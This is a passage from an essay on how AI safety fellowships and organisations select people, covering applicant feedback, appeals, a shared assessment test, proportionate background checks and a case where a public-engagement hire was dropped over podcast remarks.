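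Useful feedback may help the programme too, since many people apply again. MATS found that returning applicants did better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them got through the early stages. Feedback should help more of them improve before they reapply.

Appeals can catch some of the worst mistakes. A programme could keep the workload manageable by accepting appeals only from applicants who say it got a fact wrong or broke its own rules. Someone who did not make the first decision could review them. If 50 of 1,000 rejected applicants appealed and each case took 20 minutes, the reviewer would need about 17 hours. Anyone rejected for suspected dishonesty should see the evidence and have a chance to answer it, because in a small field the suspicion could hurt their chances at every other programme.

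One of the professionals recommended the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship as a model. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment of how well they could write, analyse a problem and communicate. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency for a two-year paid placement. AI safety fellowships could share a basic test in the same way. Someone applying to five programmes, each with a six-hour test, would save 24 hours. However, one bad result would count against her at all five, so a shared test should let people try again within a few months.

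The most intrusive checks belong with roles that involve money, power or a public voice. If reference calls and financial checks took five hours per person, checking ten finalists for a grantmaking job would take 50 hours. Checking 1,000 fellowship applicants would take 5,000 hours, and most of those people would never control a budget.

Selectors filling a public role should also review what the candidate has said in public. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer who cares deeply about extinction risk, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Transformer reports that Sherman regretted the wording and said he had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down.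 Listening to his podcast before hiring him might have prevented this in a way that testing his commitment would not.
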